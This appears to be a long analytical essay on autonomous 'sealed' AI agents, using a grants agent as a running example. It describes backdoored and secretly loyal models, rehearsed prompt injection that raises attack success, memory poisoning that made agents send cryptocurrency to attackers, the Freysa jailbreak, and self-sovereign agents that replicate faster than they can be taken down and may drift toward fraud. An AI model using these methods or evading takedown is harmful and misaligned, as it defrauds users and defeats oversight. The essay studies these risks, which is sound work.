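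Other researchers use *probes*, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity while it runs. On sleeper-agent models, probes distinguished prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe given one prompt of each kind ranks the dangerous one higher more than 99 times in 100. The probes worked even when the researchers built them without knowing the trigger.

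A probe with a high score can still give an auditor many false alarms. Suppose it catches every trigger but also flags 1% of harmless applications, and one application in 10,000 contains a trigger. The auditor would have about a hundred false alarms for every real trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that the probe's success may not carry over to another family of models, or to an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

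Some methods try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Targeted latent adversarial training*, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training, did this better than ordinary safety training in the models tested. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training does not always remove a backdoor, because a trainer can rebuild any network, with a modest increase in size, so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. The new owner would notice, however, that the model had stopped learning.

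Hidden loyalties are harder to test for than gibberish because the resulting behaviour can look like a reasonable opinion. One model in the activation-matched fine-tuning study gives politically slanted answers only when the user both claims to work for the US government and asks for a policy position. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who can only query a model can fail to detect that it was trained to favour a particular person or group.

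In August 2026 Allen and colleagues judged that, even with access to the weights, there was "no generally effective mechanism" for detecting backdoors or similar manipulation. That judgement still holds, because each success since then applies only to particular kinds of trigger or model. If a scan finds a backdoor in the grants model, that is a good reason to reject the model. A clean scan makes the simpler backdoors less likely but provides little evidence about the rest.

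### Proving how a model was trained

Another approach is to examine how the model came about. A trainer could publish a signed record that links the ingredients to the result:

record = signature over H(data), H(code), H(starting weights), H(final weights)

where H is a hash function. If the final hash matches the one in the grants agent's measurement, a verifier can follow the chain from the running agent back to the data. The record is only as good as the reason to believe it, and there are several ways to supply one.

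**Training in an enclave.** Allen and colleagues explain that an enclave can train a model and attest to who contributed data and how the training went. But *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most available enclaves run on ordinary processors, which are often too slow to train large models. It proposes having fast graphics processors outside the enclave do most of the computation, while the enclave recomputes random samples of it.

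**Cryptographic proof.** A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs that the finished model reaches a certain score on inputs an auditor chooses. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers the second kind for language models. It takes less computation because the work does not grow with the number of training steps, but a backdoored model would pass if it scored well on ordinary text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves each step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model.

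**Spot checks.** In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's machine writes a signed log as it works. For every weight update, the log holds fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. The system replays a random 1% of updates to check that they follow the declared procedure.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) trained a model with a billion weights so that anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. It released the data, the code and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step.

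| Method | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small add-on to a model | 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step; 0.2 seconds to check the final proof |
| Liu and Sharma | 100 million to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| *OPEN-1B* | 1 billion weights | Core arithmetic several times slower |

Proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at 17 seconds a step takes about two days, and a developer could accept that delay for an agent that handles real money. Proving a large model's entire training this way is much further from being practical. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that needed up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights.

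The paper's own method takes far less computation, but it offers a different kind of assurance. Suppose a trainer adds undeclared documents to 250 separate updates. If the only safeguard were random replay, with a 1% chance of checking each update, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. For 500 updates it would be 0.7%. The fingerprints make cheating harder, and in experiments the system caught harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time. But the fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the scrambled program that runs on her own machine and signs the log.

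### Why provenance does not settle behaviour

Allen and colleagues give three reasons why a record of a model's training data, such as an entry on a blockchain, does not establish how the model will behave. Recent work has weakened some of these reasons.

Their most basic objection is that a training record doesn't prove what a model was trained on, since anyone can write that a model learned only from library books. The methods above address this objection, at least for small models.

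They also argue that the model depends on the training procedure and the computing environment as well as the data. The Fourier backdoor is an extreme case, since a trainer can plant it by tampering with the random numbers used in training, even if the data and code are perfect. A complete record therefore has to include those numbers, and someone other than the trainer should supply them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using the verifier or a group of servers of which at least one is honest. A public randomness beacon might also work.

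Even an honest trainer may get different models from the same training setup. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two training runs that differ only in these tiny effects produce meaningfully different models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeated runs with the same starting model and random seed did not produce identical weights, and that such models are vulnerable to different *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around safety training.

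The survey's third reason is that this randomness makes checking weights against a training process infeasible "even in principle", which now looks too strong. *OPEN-1B* appeared a month after the survey and allows this check. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* notes that DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, also has a fully repeatable training process. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix arithmetic of NVIDIA's graphics processors exactly on ordinary processors, so verifiers may eventually be able to repeat training that nobody designed to be repeatable. Repeatable training is clearly possible, though still expensive and uncommon.

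Suppose a verifier has a record of every document, line of code and random number used to train the grants model, and has confirmed that together they produce exactly these weights. The training data could still include the 250 poisoned pages, which the company collected from the web in good faith and declared with everything else, or the numbers from the teacher model that favors skate parks. The record shows what went into the model but not what the model learned from it, and nobody can work that out by reading billions of words.

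The record is most useful once someone has a suspicion. If an investigator notices an odd phrase in the cousin's application, she can search the declared data for it. Liu and Sharma designed their log to support such searches, including checks that a particular document was absent. If the phrase appears in 250 otherwise unrelated web pages, she can ask who wrote them.

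## Influence through chosen inputs

Suppose the investigator examines the grants agent and finds a neutral prompt, no backdoor in the model, and no odd phrase in the training data. The developer could still have arranged her cousin's win by writing his application for him. A *chosen input* is material that someone writes or selects so that an agent reading it through an ordinary channel will act in a particular way. Here the ordinary channel is the web form, which the developer can use like anyone else.

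### A channel or a person

Non-interference requires that the public would see the same thing if all the operator's inputs were purged, but it doesn't specify which inputs are the operator's. On a *channel reading*, they are whatever came through a privileged route, such as a maintenance port or a signed command. On a *person reading*, they are everything the operator wrote, even an application she submitted through the public form under a false name.

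A sealed agent can pass the test on the channel reading. On the person reading, no useful agent that takes anonymous applications can pass. Suppose n applications, x₁ to xₙ, arrive in one week and the developer wrote all of them. Purging them leaves nothing, so the test requires

Pr[O(x₁, …, xₙ) = o] = Pr[O(no applications) = o] for every possible record of outputs o

But the form is anonymous, so the agent would receive the same texts if n strangers had written them. The equation therefore has to hold for strangers too, and an agent that satisfies it behaves every week as if nobody had applied.

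The remedy is to attach a verified name to every application so that the program can discard the developer's. Everyone would then have to prove who they are, because an unnamed application might be hers. Some honest applicants have no identity documents, and whoever checks the documents gains the power to exclude applicants. The check also identifies only the sender, so the developer could still write an application for her cousin to submit under his own name.

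Checking only the winner and refusing to pay the developer's relatives would be cheaper. That would stop the cousin, but not a friend who had agreed to share the money with the developer. Human grant-makers have the same problem, and they ask people to declare conflicts of interest because they cannot prove that none exist.

### Rehearsal on a private copy

Anyone can write to the agent, but the developer has a much better idea of what to write. She knows the model, the tools, the exact wording of the prompt and the order in which the control loop lists the applications. She can also practice on her own computer with a copy of the whole program. The copy lacks the real wallet key, but she doesn't need the key to practice.

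Suppose one draft application in 50 beats the competition. If she tests 200 drafts on her copy, and each has an independent chance, the probability that she finds a winner is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

An outsider who submits a single draft has a 2% chance.

The 98% is her chance of a win in rehearsal, which may not carry over to the real contest. She cannot see that week's other applications, so she has to practise against old or invented ones. If all her drafts are equally good and each wins one run in 50 by chance, the one that won in rehearsal still has only a 2% chance when she submits it. Rehearsal helps to the extent that some drafts are better than others. If one draft in 50 wins half the time and the others almost never win, she can run each of her 200 drafts ten times, pick one that wins repeatedly and submit it with about a 50% chance of winning.

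In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much rehearsing an attack helps someone who plants instructions in a web page to divert an agent from its task. Their system put the planted text in a sandboxed page and ran the agent. If the attack failed, one model analyzed why and another rewrote the text. The system then reset the sandbox to the same state and tried again, up to 64 times.

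The original texts worked on between 0.49% and 4.00% of the 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent's model. After rewriting, they worked on 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and at least 78.81% for each of the other five models. The search stopped at the first success, so some of the successful texts may have worked by chance.

These results also suggest that a formula like 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ is only a rough guide. If all 64 tries had been independent, each with the original success rate, the attacks would have worked on about 27% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 73% for Sonnet 5. The actual rate was much higher for GPT-5.5, presumably because the attacker learned from each failure, and much lower for Sonnet 5, which suggests that a model that resists one version of a trick tends to resist the others.

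VentureBeat gives a similar example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 24th, but it was only 78.6% after 200.

### What reduces the advantage

If the developer publishes the prompt, code, settings and weights, everyone can rehearse as she does. She still has a head start, because she could rehearse for months before launch. Publication also gives everyone a reason to rehearse, which gives an applicant who can pay for thousands of test runs an edge over a village library that just describes what it needs.

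Fresh randomness removes the part of her advantage that comes from luck. The program could use random numbers that a public beacon issues after applications close, so that she can't rehearse with the same numbers. This does little against a draft that wins consistently. To make such a draft win less often, the program could have the model name five finalists and then draw lots. Even a perfect application would then win only 20% of the time, but the agent would pass over its top-rated application four weeks out of five.

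#### Fees and the Freysa contest

Anyone could pay a fee to send a message to Freysa, an agent that played a series of public games. It went live on 22 November 2024 with a single rule, never to transfer its money, according to Bitcoinist. Whoever talked it into breaking the rule would get the whole prize pool. The developers kept 30% of each fee and the rest went into the pool. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a limit of $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*.

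The 482nd attempt won $47,316.05. The winner convinced the agent that its function for paying out money was also for accepting it, and then offered a donation. The winner wrote through the same channel as every other player, and nobody broke into the machine or stole a key. If interference means acting outside that channel, nobody interfered with the agent.

By then a message cost $449.22, and the 195 players had averaged two or three attempts each, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The rising price probably discouraged blind guessing. But a fee applies only to messages sent to the real agent. If the grants agent charged $10 per application, an outsider who tested 200 drafts on it would spend $2,000 to win $1,000, while the developer could test hers privately and pay $10. Unless everyone else can also test privately, a fee increases her advantage.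 It also keeps out people who cannot afford it.

Limits on the number of applications have the same weakness, since they don't apply to the copy on her laptop. They also work only if the program can detect when two applications come from one person, which again requires checking identities.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

An application can contain instructions as well as information, and language models do not reliably distinguish the two. Researchers use the term *indirect prompt injection* for hiding instructions in material that an agent reads during a task. In 2026, several groups measured how often it works.

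*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to divert agents. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action without revealing it in its answer to the user. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives recent models' results on that benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own tests. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks with a fixed goal to attacks that push the agent toward a wrong result close to its actual task.

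| Test | Models | Success on one attempt, or on average | Success after more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | 13 models | 0.5–8.5% | |
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Instructions hidden in content (TechRepublic) | Three GPT-5.6 models | 2.94–3.77% | |
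| Fixed goal (*On Task, Off Track*) | Seven models | 0.0–2.2% | 1.5–5.9% after 3 |
| Wrong result close to the task (*On Task, Off Track*) | Seven models | 3.4–16.4% | 7.5–32.4% after 3 |
| Text rewritten after each failure (Chen and colleagues) | Seven models | 0.49–4.00% | 30.66–95.41% after up to 64 |

The best current models are hard to divert with ready-made attacks. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on most recent models from other companies succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time after 15 attempts. But the benchmark uses attacks written against earlier models. Anthropic leaves out any model that took part in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it. A developer who rehearses is tailoring her attacks in the same way. The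 figures also change as the benchmark is updated. The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but the later system card put it at 4.8%, probably because several hundred new attacks had been added to the benchmark.

The cousin's aim is also easier to achieve. The grants agent will pay somebody, and he only wants it to pay him, which is a wrong result close to the task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks with a fixed goal worked 0.8% of the time on the first attempt, and attacks toward a nearby wrong result worked 13.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that rewritten attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks when they only had to change GPT-5.5's answer, and on 29% when the agent had to change something in its surroundings, such as a file. The cousin only has to change the model's answer, because the grants model names a winner and ordinary code then signs the payment.

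Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for the kind of attack they tested, because the participants had more information than a typical attacker. The participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, but they could not see the full definitions of the agent's tools. The developer of a sealed agent wrote or chose those tools, so the bound does not apply to her.

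To run the model inside the enclave, the developer needs weights that she can download, but the most robust models in the table run only on their makers' servers. Two of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, have public weights, but rewritten attacks worked on about 95% of tasks for both. A developer who wants better resistance may have to trust an outside provider, as the makers of tee_hee_he did, and give up some of what the enclave offers.

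#### Rules and filters

A flat prohibition can hold up well. In a 2026 challenge described by the programmer Simon Willison, people made about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent running on Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. The agent's prompt included a rule never to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. The grants agent cannot have an equally simple rule, because it has to pay someone based on what applicants write.

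A separate filter could screen applications for planted instructions. This is worth doing because models often follow instructions that they can recognise as attacks. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases in which a model followed a planted instruction, the same model flagged the page when asked only to look for attacks. However, a filter would also flag some honest applications. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at this task, wrongly flagged about 14 or 15 clean pages in 100, while a small model trained for the task wrongly flagged between one and seven. This type of filter also would not catch a polished application that contains no instructions.

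### Choosing what the agent reads

The developer can also influence the agent without writing to it. Suppose the agent may search local news to judge how much each town needs a project. She could help a newspaper produce ten accurate articles about bored teenagers in her cousin's town. The agent would then read ten articles about teenagers and perhaps none about the library's leaking roof. She would not be an operator, because she doesn't control the search service and only adds to what it can find, as anyone may.

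The cousin can also improve his chances by choosing when to apply. If 20 people apply in an ordinary week and all have an equal chance, his is 5%. In a holiday week with only four applicants, it is 25%. He could also apply ten times in an ordinary week under different names, which would give him 10 of the 29 entries, or a chance of about 34%.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same trick could work on an agent that trades cryptocurrency and considers social media sentiment. Someone could use many fake accounts to praise a token until the agent buys it, then sell her own holdings at the higher price.

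#### Planted memories

Patlan and colleagues examined ElizaOS, a framework whose agents together managed more than $25 million. Most of the study concerns memory, but in a first test they connected an agent to an X account and a wallet, then asked it in a reply on X to send a little cryptocurrency to their own address. The agent sent real money. The same request failed after they had the program mark all outside text as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

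That defence did not protect the agent's memory. In one demonstration, an attacker sent the agent a long message on Discord. The agent answered only the harmless last line but stored the whole message. It used the same memory on every platform, so when a different user on X later asked for a transfer, the program retrieved the stored text and the agent sent the money to the attacker.

To compare the two methods, the researchers tested four models on cryptocurrency tasks. Planted instructions almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but planted memories worked 55.1% of the time on the most advanced model. The models are old now, and the researchers wrote the false records straight into the agent's memory, so the rate applies only once an attacker has got them there. Fine-tuning a small model on examples of such attacks cut the share of simple tasks in which it followed planted memories from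 85.1% to 1.7%.

If the grants agent keeps old applications and looks them up when it judges new ones, the developer could use an early application to influence a later decision. In the first week, she might submit one that has no chance of winning but includes a made-up account of how well skate parks have done elsewhere. When the cousin applies in the third week, the agent retrieves it as a similar case. The enclave stops the host from altering the agent's memory, but it also protects this record.

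Patlan and colleagues discuss two stricter safeguards. A program could pay only addresses on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm each payment. They warn that both make an agent less useful. A fixed list would not work for an agent that pays someone new every week, and a person who can refuse a payment is an operator, so the agent would no longer be independent.

#### What Moltbook owners supply

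Owners on Moltbook commonly shape their agents by giving them material to read. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to learn why some agents kept producing varied posts while most became repetitive. Of the owners surveyed, 53% had supplied material of their own and 45% had given their agent a persona. All but three had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week.

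Several owners chose the source material and let their agents write the posts. One had long conversations with his agent about books that had influenced him, and said, "I gave my agent a library card". Another gave his agent material on theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and was surprised by themes he had never asked for. A third noticed that his agent, which wrote about the cost of food, was "always responding to the same stuff", so he widened its subject to finance.

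Owners of agents with varied output did not intervene noticeably more often than other owners, but they changed different things. In their most recent change, 39% had adjusted the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of owners whose agents were less varied. Lai and colleagues did not assign these changes at random, and they chose agents partly for being distinctive, so the study cannot show that the changes caused the variety. Moltbook also keeps no record of whether an owner drafted or edited a post, so some of the variety may come from the owners' own writing.

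These owners had privileged access to their agents, so they were operators. An enclave would have ended the weekly adjustments, but an owner could still have published an essay about slugs where the agent was likely to find it. Other agents also have an influence, since 34 of the 50 owners who answered the question said that reactions from other agents affected their own agents quite a bit or a great deal. An owner with several accounts could supply some of those reactions herself.

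### Persuasion and manipulation

The web form is there to give applicants some influence over the agent's decision. If they had none, the agent would have to pick winners without regard to what they wrote, which a lottery could do more simply. A workable standard therefore has to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

One reasonable way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation is by whether the agent is influenced through true and relevant reasons. If the cousin truthfully explains that 400 teenagers live within walking distance of the site, he persuades the agent by giving it a reason to choose him. Manipulation works by other means, such as a false statement, a text disguised as an instruction from the program, or a phrase that happens to sway the model although it contains no information about the project. The developer's 200 drafts could include phrases of this last kind, and she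 might not know why they work.

To test this, someone other than the applicant can rewrite each application in plain words, keeping all the facts, and run the selection again many times. If the cousin's chances stay about the same, the facts were probably responsible, but if they fall sharply, the wording probably was. The program could also routinely have a separate model reduce each application to a standard summary before judging. Some good projects would lose important detail, and a determined applicant could tailor the text to influence the summarising model instead.

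Rewriting does not reveal false facts or facts that someone left out. The ten accurate articles about teenagers would pass this test, for instance. To detect that kind of selection, an investigator has to find what the agent didn't read, add it and see whether the winner changes.

The developer can also give her cousin an unfair advantage without manipulating anyone, just as she could by giving him hints about a secret rubric. She might tell him to put the number of people who would benefit in his first sentence. Because the figure is true and relevant, neither filtering nor rewriting his application would reveal anything wrong with it. She could prevent the unfairness by printing the same advice on the web form.

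## Whether the launching developer is still the agent's author

If the developer coaches her cousin and he wins, most people would call the payment her doing. Much of what a sealed agent does is harder to attribute, because nobody planned it. Suppose the grants agent's prompt contains the sentence "Favour events that bring a whole village together." In week 40, a committee from a village the developer has never heard of asks for $1,000 for a firework display. The agent picks the committee and the program pays. At the display, a rocket flies into the crowd and injures a child.

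### Three questions about one payment

Someone who asks whether the developer is the author of that payment might want to know whose choices explain it, who could have prevented it, or who must answer for the harm. These can be different people.

| Party | Do its choices help explain the payment? | Could it have stopped the payment that week? | Must it answer for the injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Yes, because it applied | Yes, by not applying | Very probably, because it fired the rockets |
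| Launching developer | Yes, through the prompt | No | Perhaps, if a careful person would have excluded dangerous projects |
| Company that trained the model | Yes, through the model's tastes | No | Probably not |
| Host | Hardly | Yes, by switching off the machine | Probably not, since it could not read the application |

A proof of independence supports the "No" in the developer's row and rules out a secret order from her as an explanation. It changes nothing else in the table. But before launch, she could have prevented the payment by adding one line to the prompt or the code.

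Explanation comes in degrees, and anyone with the prompt and the model can estimate them. Suppose that in reruns of week 40 the committee wins 60% of the time with the developer's sentence in the prompt and 20% without it. If the sentence never hurts the committee's chances, the share of its wins that depended on the sentence is

(0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 2/3

All of the wins depended on the application, since a committee that doesn't apply cannot win. The two shares add up to 167%, so shares of authorship in this sense don't have to total 100%. Showing that the agent or an applicant contributed a great deal therefore doesn't show that the developer contributed little.

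### Designers who have left

The case for calling her the author even after she has locked herself out draws on a debate about free will, in which philosophers imagine people whom somebody else designed. Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), tells four stories about a Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for selfish reasons. In every story Plum meets the usual conditions of *compatibilists*, who believe that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do. He acts on desires that he wants to act on, for example, and he would have responded to some reasons for not killing her. The stories differ in how he came to reason selfishly:

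1. Neuroscientists direct his reasoning by pushing buttons while he thinks.
2. Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly, but cannot control him directly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible when scientists manipulate him by pushing buttons, and that no difference between one story and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either, so compatibilism is false.

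The step in Pereboom's argument that matters for a sealed agent is from scientists who control Plum with buttons to scientists who programmed him in advance. An agent with an operator is like the first Plum, and an agent in a working enclave is like the second. Pereboom thinks it doesn't matter whether the scientists programmed Plum two seconds or thirty years before the killing. If Pereboom is right, taking away the developer's login does not make the agent any freer.

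Alfred Mele's zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), doesn't even involve programming. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, so she can work out which fertilised egg will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She assembles that egg, atom by atom, and never intervenes again. Ernie grows up sane and self-controlled, thinks the matter over and does what she planned. Many readers feel that Ernie isn't responsible. His egg also doesn't seem to differ in any important way from an ordinary egg in the same universe. If both of these judgments are right, nobody in that universe is responsible for anything. Mele doesn't endorse this conclusion and remains neutral about compatibilism.

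Both arguments are about whether the designed person is free, so concluding that the designer is the author requires another step. That step has to come before the end of the argument, because if earlier events excuse Plum in the ordinary world, they also excuse the neuroscientists and the developer of the grants agent. Pereboom accepts a conclusion of this kind, since he doubts that anyone deserves blame in the fullest sense.

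The most natural place to draw the line is between an action that someone else planned and one that has only ordinary causes. Diana wanted the event and built Ernie to produce it. The developer who wrote a prompt to suit her cousin did much the same, though she raised the odds of the result rather than guaranteeing it. She is the author of the payment to him in a strong sense, whether or not she kept a login. But she had no plan that involved fireworks. Her prompt helps explain the payment to the committee much as an upbringing helps explain an adult's choice of career, and manipulation arguments give little reason to call that payment hers in the same sense.

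Some compatibilists reverse Pereboom's argument. In *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008), Michael McKenna suggests starting from the ordinary Plum, since holding him responsible is at least not obviously wrong. If no difference between the stories matters, the programmed Plum may be responsible too. That would not excuse the neuroscientists, because two people can both be fully responsible for the same act, as when one hires the other to commit a murder.

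### What would make the agent an author

McKenna assumes in his reply that Plum is the kind of being that can be responsible. Theories of autonomy set conditions for this capacity, and they differ on whether an agent's history matters.

#### Present structure

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argues that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict takes a drug because he craves it, but wishes the craving did not move him. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad that it moves him. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he could not have stopped himself. Frankfurt calls a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it a *wanton*, and does not count it as a person.

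On this view it doesn't matter where the structure came from. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt considers a devil or neurologist who controls somebody. The victim is only a marionette if the controller adjusts every thought as it occurs, but if the controller gives him a stable character and then leaves it alone, he can be responsible for what he does with it. This resembles the contrast Nous Research drew between an agent and a puppet, and the enclave is useful here because it rules out the marionette case.

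On Frankfurt's account, the agent would still have to want things, have preferences about which of its wants should guide it, and act on those preferences. If it wrote in its log that it was glad to favour villages, that would be weak evidence, since a model will readily write this after reading a prompt that favours villages. It would be better evidence if the agent noticed a habit in its own past decisions, rejected it for a reason nobody had supplied, and then behaved differently across many kinds of application. Even that would leave open whether a language model wants anything at all.

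#### History

John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), objects that a perfectly harmonious set of desires may itself be the product of manipulation. He asks instead how a desire developed. A person is autonomous with respect to it if

- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance; and
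- her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Applying this to the grants agent would require telling it the truth about its own past. If the prompt favours small towns because the developer's cousin lives in one, the agent would have to learn this and consider whether it would have accepted the instruction knowing the reason. No agent existed before training that could have resisted it, so only the hypothetical half of the first condition can apply to what training instilled. The condition on reflection is even harder to meet. If the company rewarded the model for approving of its instructions, the model's approval may just be another result of the training it is supposed to judge.

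Sealing can also stop an agent from disowning its developer's instructions. Suppose the agent concludes that the rule about small towns is corrupt. If the developer fixed the prompt before launch and gave the agent no way to change it, the same protection that keeps her out also stops the agent from removing her instruction. The agent could only refuse to follow it every week.

An agent that met either philosopher's conditions would be an author of its payments in a sense the coin-flipping program could not be, but the developer's sentence would still explain two-thirds of the committee's wins.

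### Whether authorship fades

A developer might accept all this for the first few weeks and still say that after two years the program is no longer hers. Her design may explain less of the agent's behavior over time, for three reasons. The agent's memory fills with its own decisions, until it holds dozens of precedents alongside her one-page prompt. It meets applications she never imagined. And if she let it rewrite its instructions, less and less of her text remains.

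The last of these is easy to put in numbers. If the agent replaces a random 2% of its instructions every week, the share of the original text that remains after a year is

0.98⁵² ≈ 35%

and after three years it is about 4%. This overstates how quickly her influence disappears, though. An agent that was following her text made the first edits, and an agent that was following those edits made the next ones. She also decided that it could edit at all. And, as with MJ Rathbun's instructions, nobody may be able to tell later whose words are whose.

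A cleaner test is to launch two copies of the agent, one with her sentence about villages and one without, give them the same applications for two years and compare whom they pay. Several pairs would be better, because the model's choices are partly random. If the payments grow more alike, the influence of her sentence has faded. But they might also grow further apart. An early grant to a village fête could become a precedent for more, until by the second year one copy pays for little else. Her influence would then have grown while she became less able to predict its results, and people who say that authorship fades often mean only this loss of foresight.

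Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe the extreme case. A *self-sovereign agent* earns its own money, pays for its own computing, copies itself to new machines and updates its own tools and code. They call this way of releasing a program "launch-and-detach". Such an agent pays its way if its expected revenue E[R] covers its operating costs,

E[R] ≥ C

and its family of copies survives if new copies start faster than anyone can take them down,

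λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

An enclave does not help an agent meet either condition. The grants agent earns nothing, so its $100,000 lasts 100 weeks, and its host can switch it off at any time. Once a self-sovereign agent has launched, the question of who could have prevented one of its acts may have no good answer, because no single host can stop the agent. As of April, Qu and colleagues knew of no complete self-sovereign agent, though several projects had built parts of one.

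They expect such an agent's behaviour to drift from its original design as it produces offspring and changes its strategies and internal parameters, perhaps so far that a court would struggle to trace a harmful act to a particular person. An agent that seeks revenue might discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, although nobody designed it to do either.

Qu and colleagues analyse only agents that never rewrite their highest-level goals, which the developer sets. They chose this restriction to make the risks easier to study, but it also matters for authorship, because the part of the design that explains most about the agent's behaviour stays as the developer made it. If an agent with the goal of sustained revenue turns to fraud in its third year, the developer didn't choose the fraud, but she chose a goal that fraud serves and didn't include anything that might have ruled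 it out.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made the classic argument that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing enough about what will happen and being able to influence it. Unlike the maker of an ordinary machine, who can predict how it will behave if people use it properly, someone who builds a machine that keeps learning cannot, even in principle, predict what it will later do. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from writing code to creating "software organisms". If nobody has enough control, blaming anybody would be unjust, and he thinks society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

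The argument fits a sealed agent better than it fitted most machines of 2004, because the developer gives up her influence as well as her foresight. But it asks for more foresight than people normally need. She can't say which week will go wrong, yet she can run thousands of trial applications before launch and count the bad results. If one payment in 1,000 goes to a project that hurts somebody, the chance of at least one such payment in the agent's 100 weeks is

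1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A developer who knows that figure and launches anyway has accepted a risk of nearly one in ten on other people's behalf. She may be right to accept it, but she can't claim that the harm was unimaginable.

Sven Nyholm replies differently in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), pointing out that self-driving cars and military robots don't usually act alone. They pursue goals that people have given them, supervised by people who can stop them or change their software, and those people are responsible much as a commander or an employer is. This seems right for most agents in use today, but it works less well for the grants agent because an enclave removes that supervision.

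The developer's lack of control doesn't reopen the whole responsibility gap, because she gave up that control on purpose. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame him for drinking before he drove rather than for his slow reactions. Philosophers call this *tracing* because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice that the person controlled. The developer has to justify launching an agent that she could not correct, and sometimes she can. If donors feared that she would steal the money, locking herself out helped them. A developer who tested carefully, capped each payment at $1,000 and excluded dangerous projects has a good justification even if a child is later hurt. There may still be some harms for which nobody is to blame, as with other accidents.

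### Remedies that reach the agent and its makers

An injured family may care less about blame than about who will pay the hospital. Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal identity, somewhat like a company's, so that people could sue them and courts could fine them, restrain them, or require them to carry insurance or post a bond. Their reason is practical, and the status would not imply human-like rights. They also warn that people could use an agent to escape blame for harm they had arranged.

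They answer that remedies should be "remedial rather than exculpatory". A court should be able to freeze or seize the agent's funds, while people who materially enable its deployment or benefit from it should stay liable, especially if they left out safeguards that the law required. The developer's liability then depends largely on where the agent's money goes. Qu and colleagues describe agents that keep all their revenue, agents that share a wallet with their developer, and agents that pay the developer a kind of tax once their balance passes a threshold. They expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first. A developer who receives this money would find it hard to argue that she no longer has anything to do with the agent.

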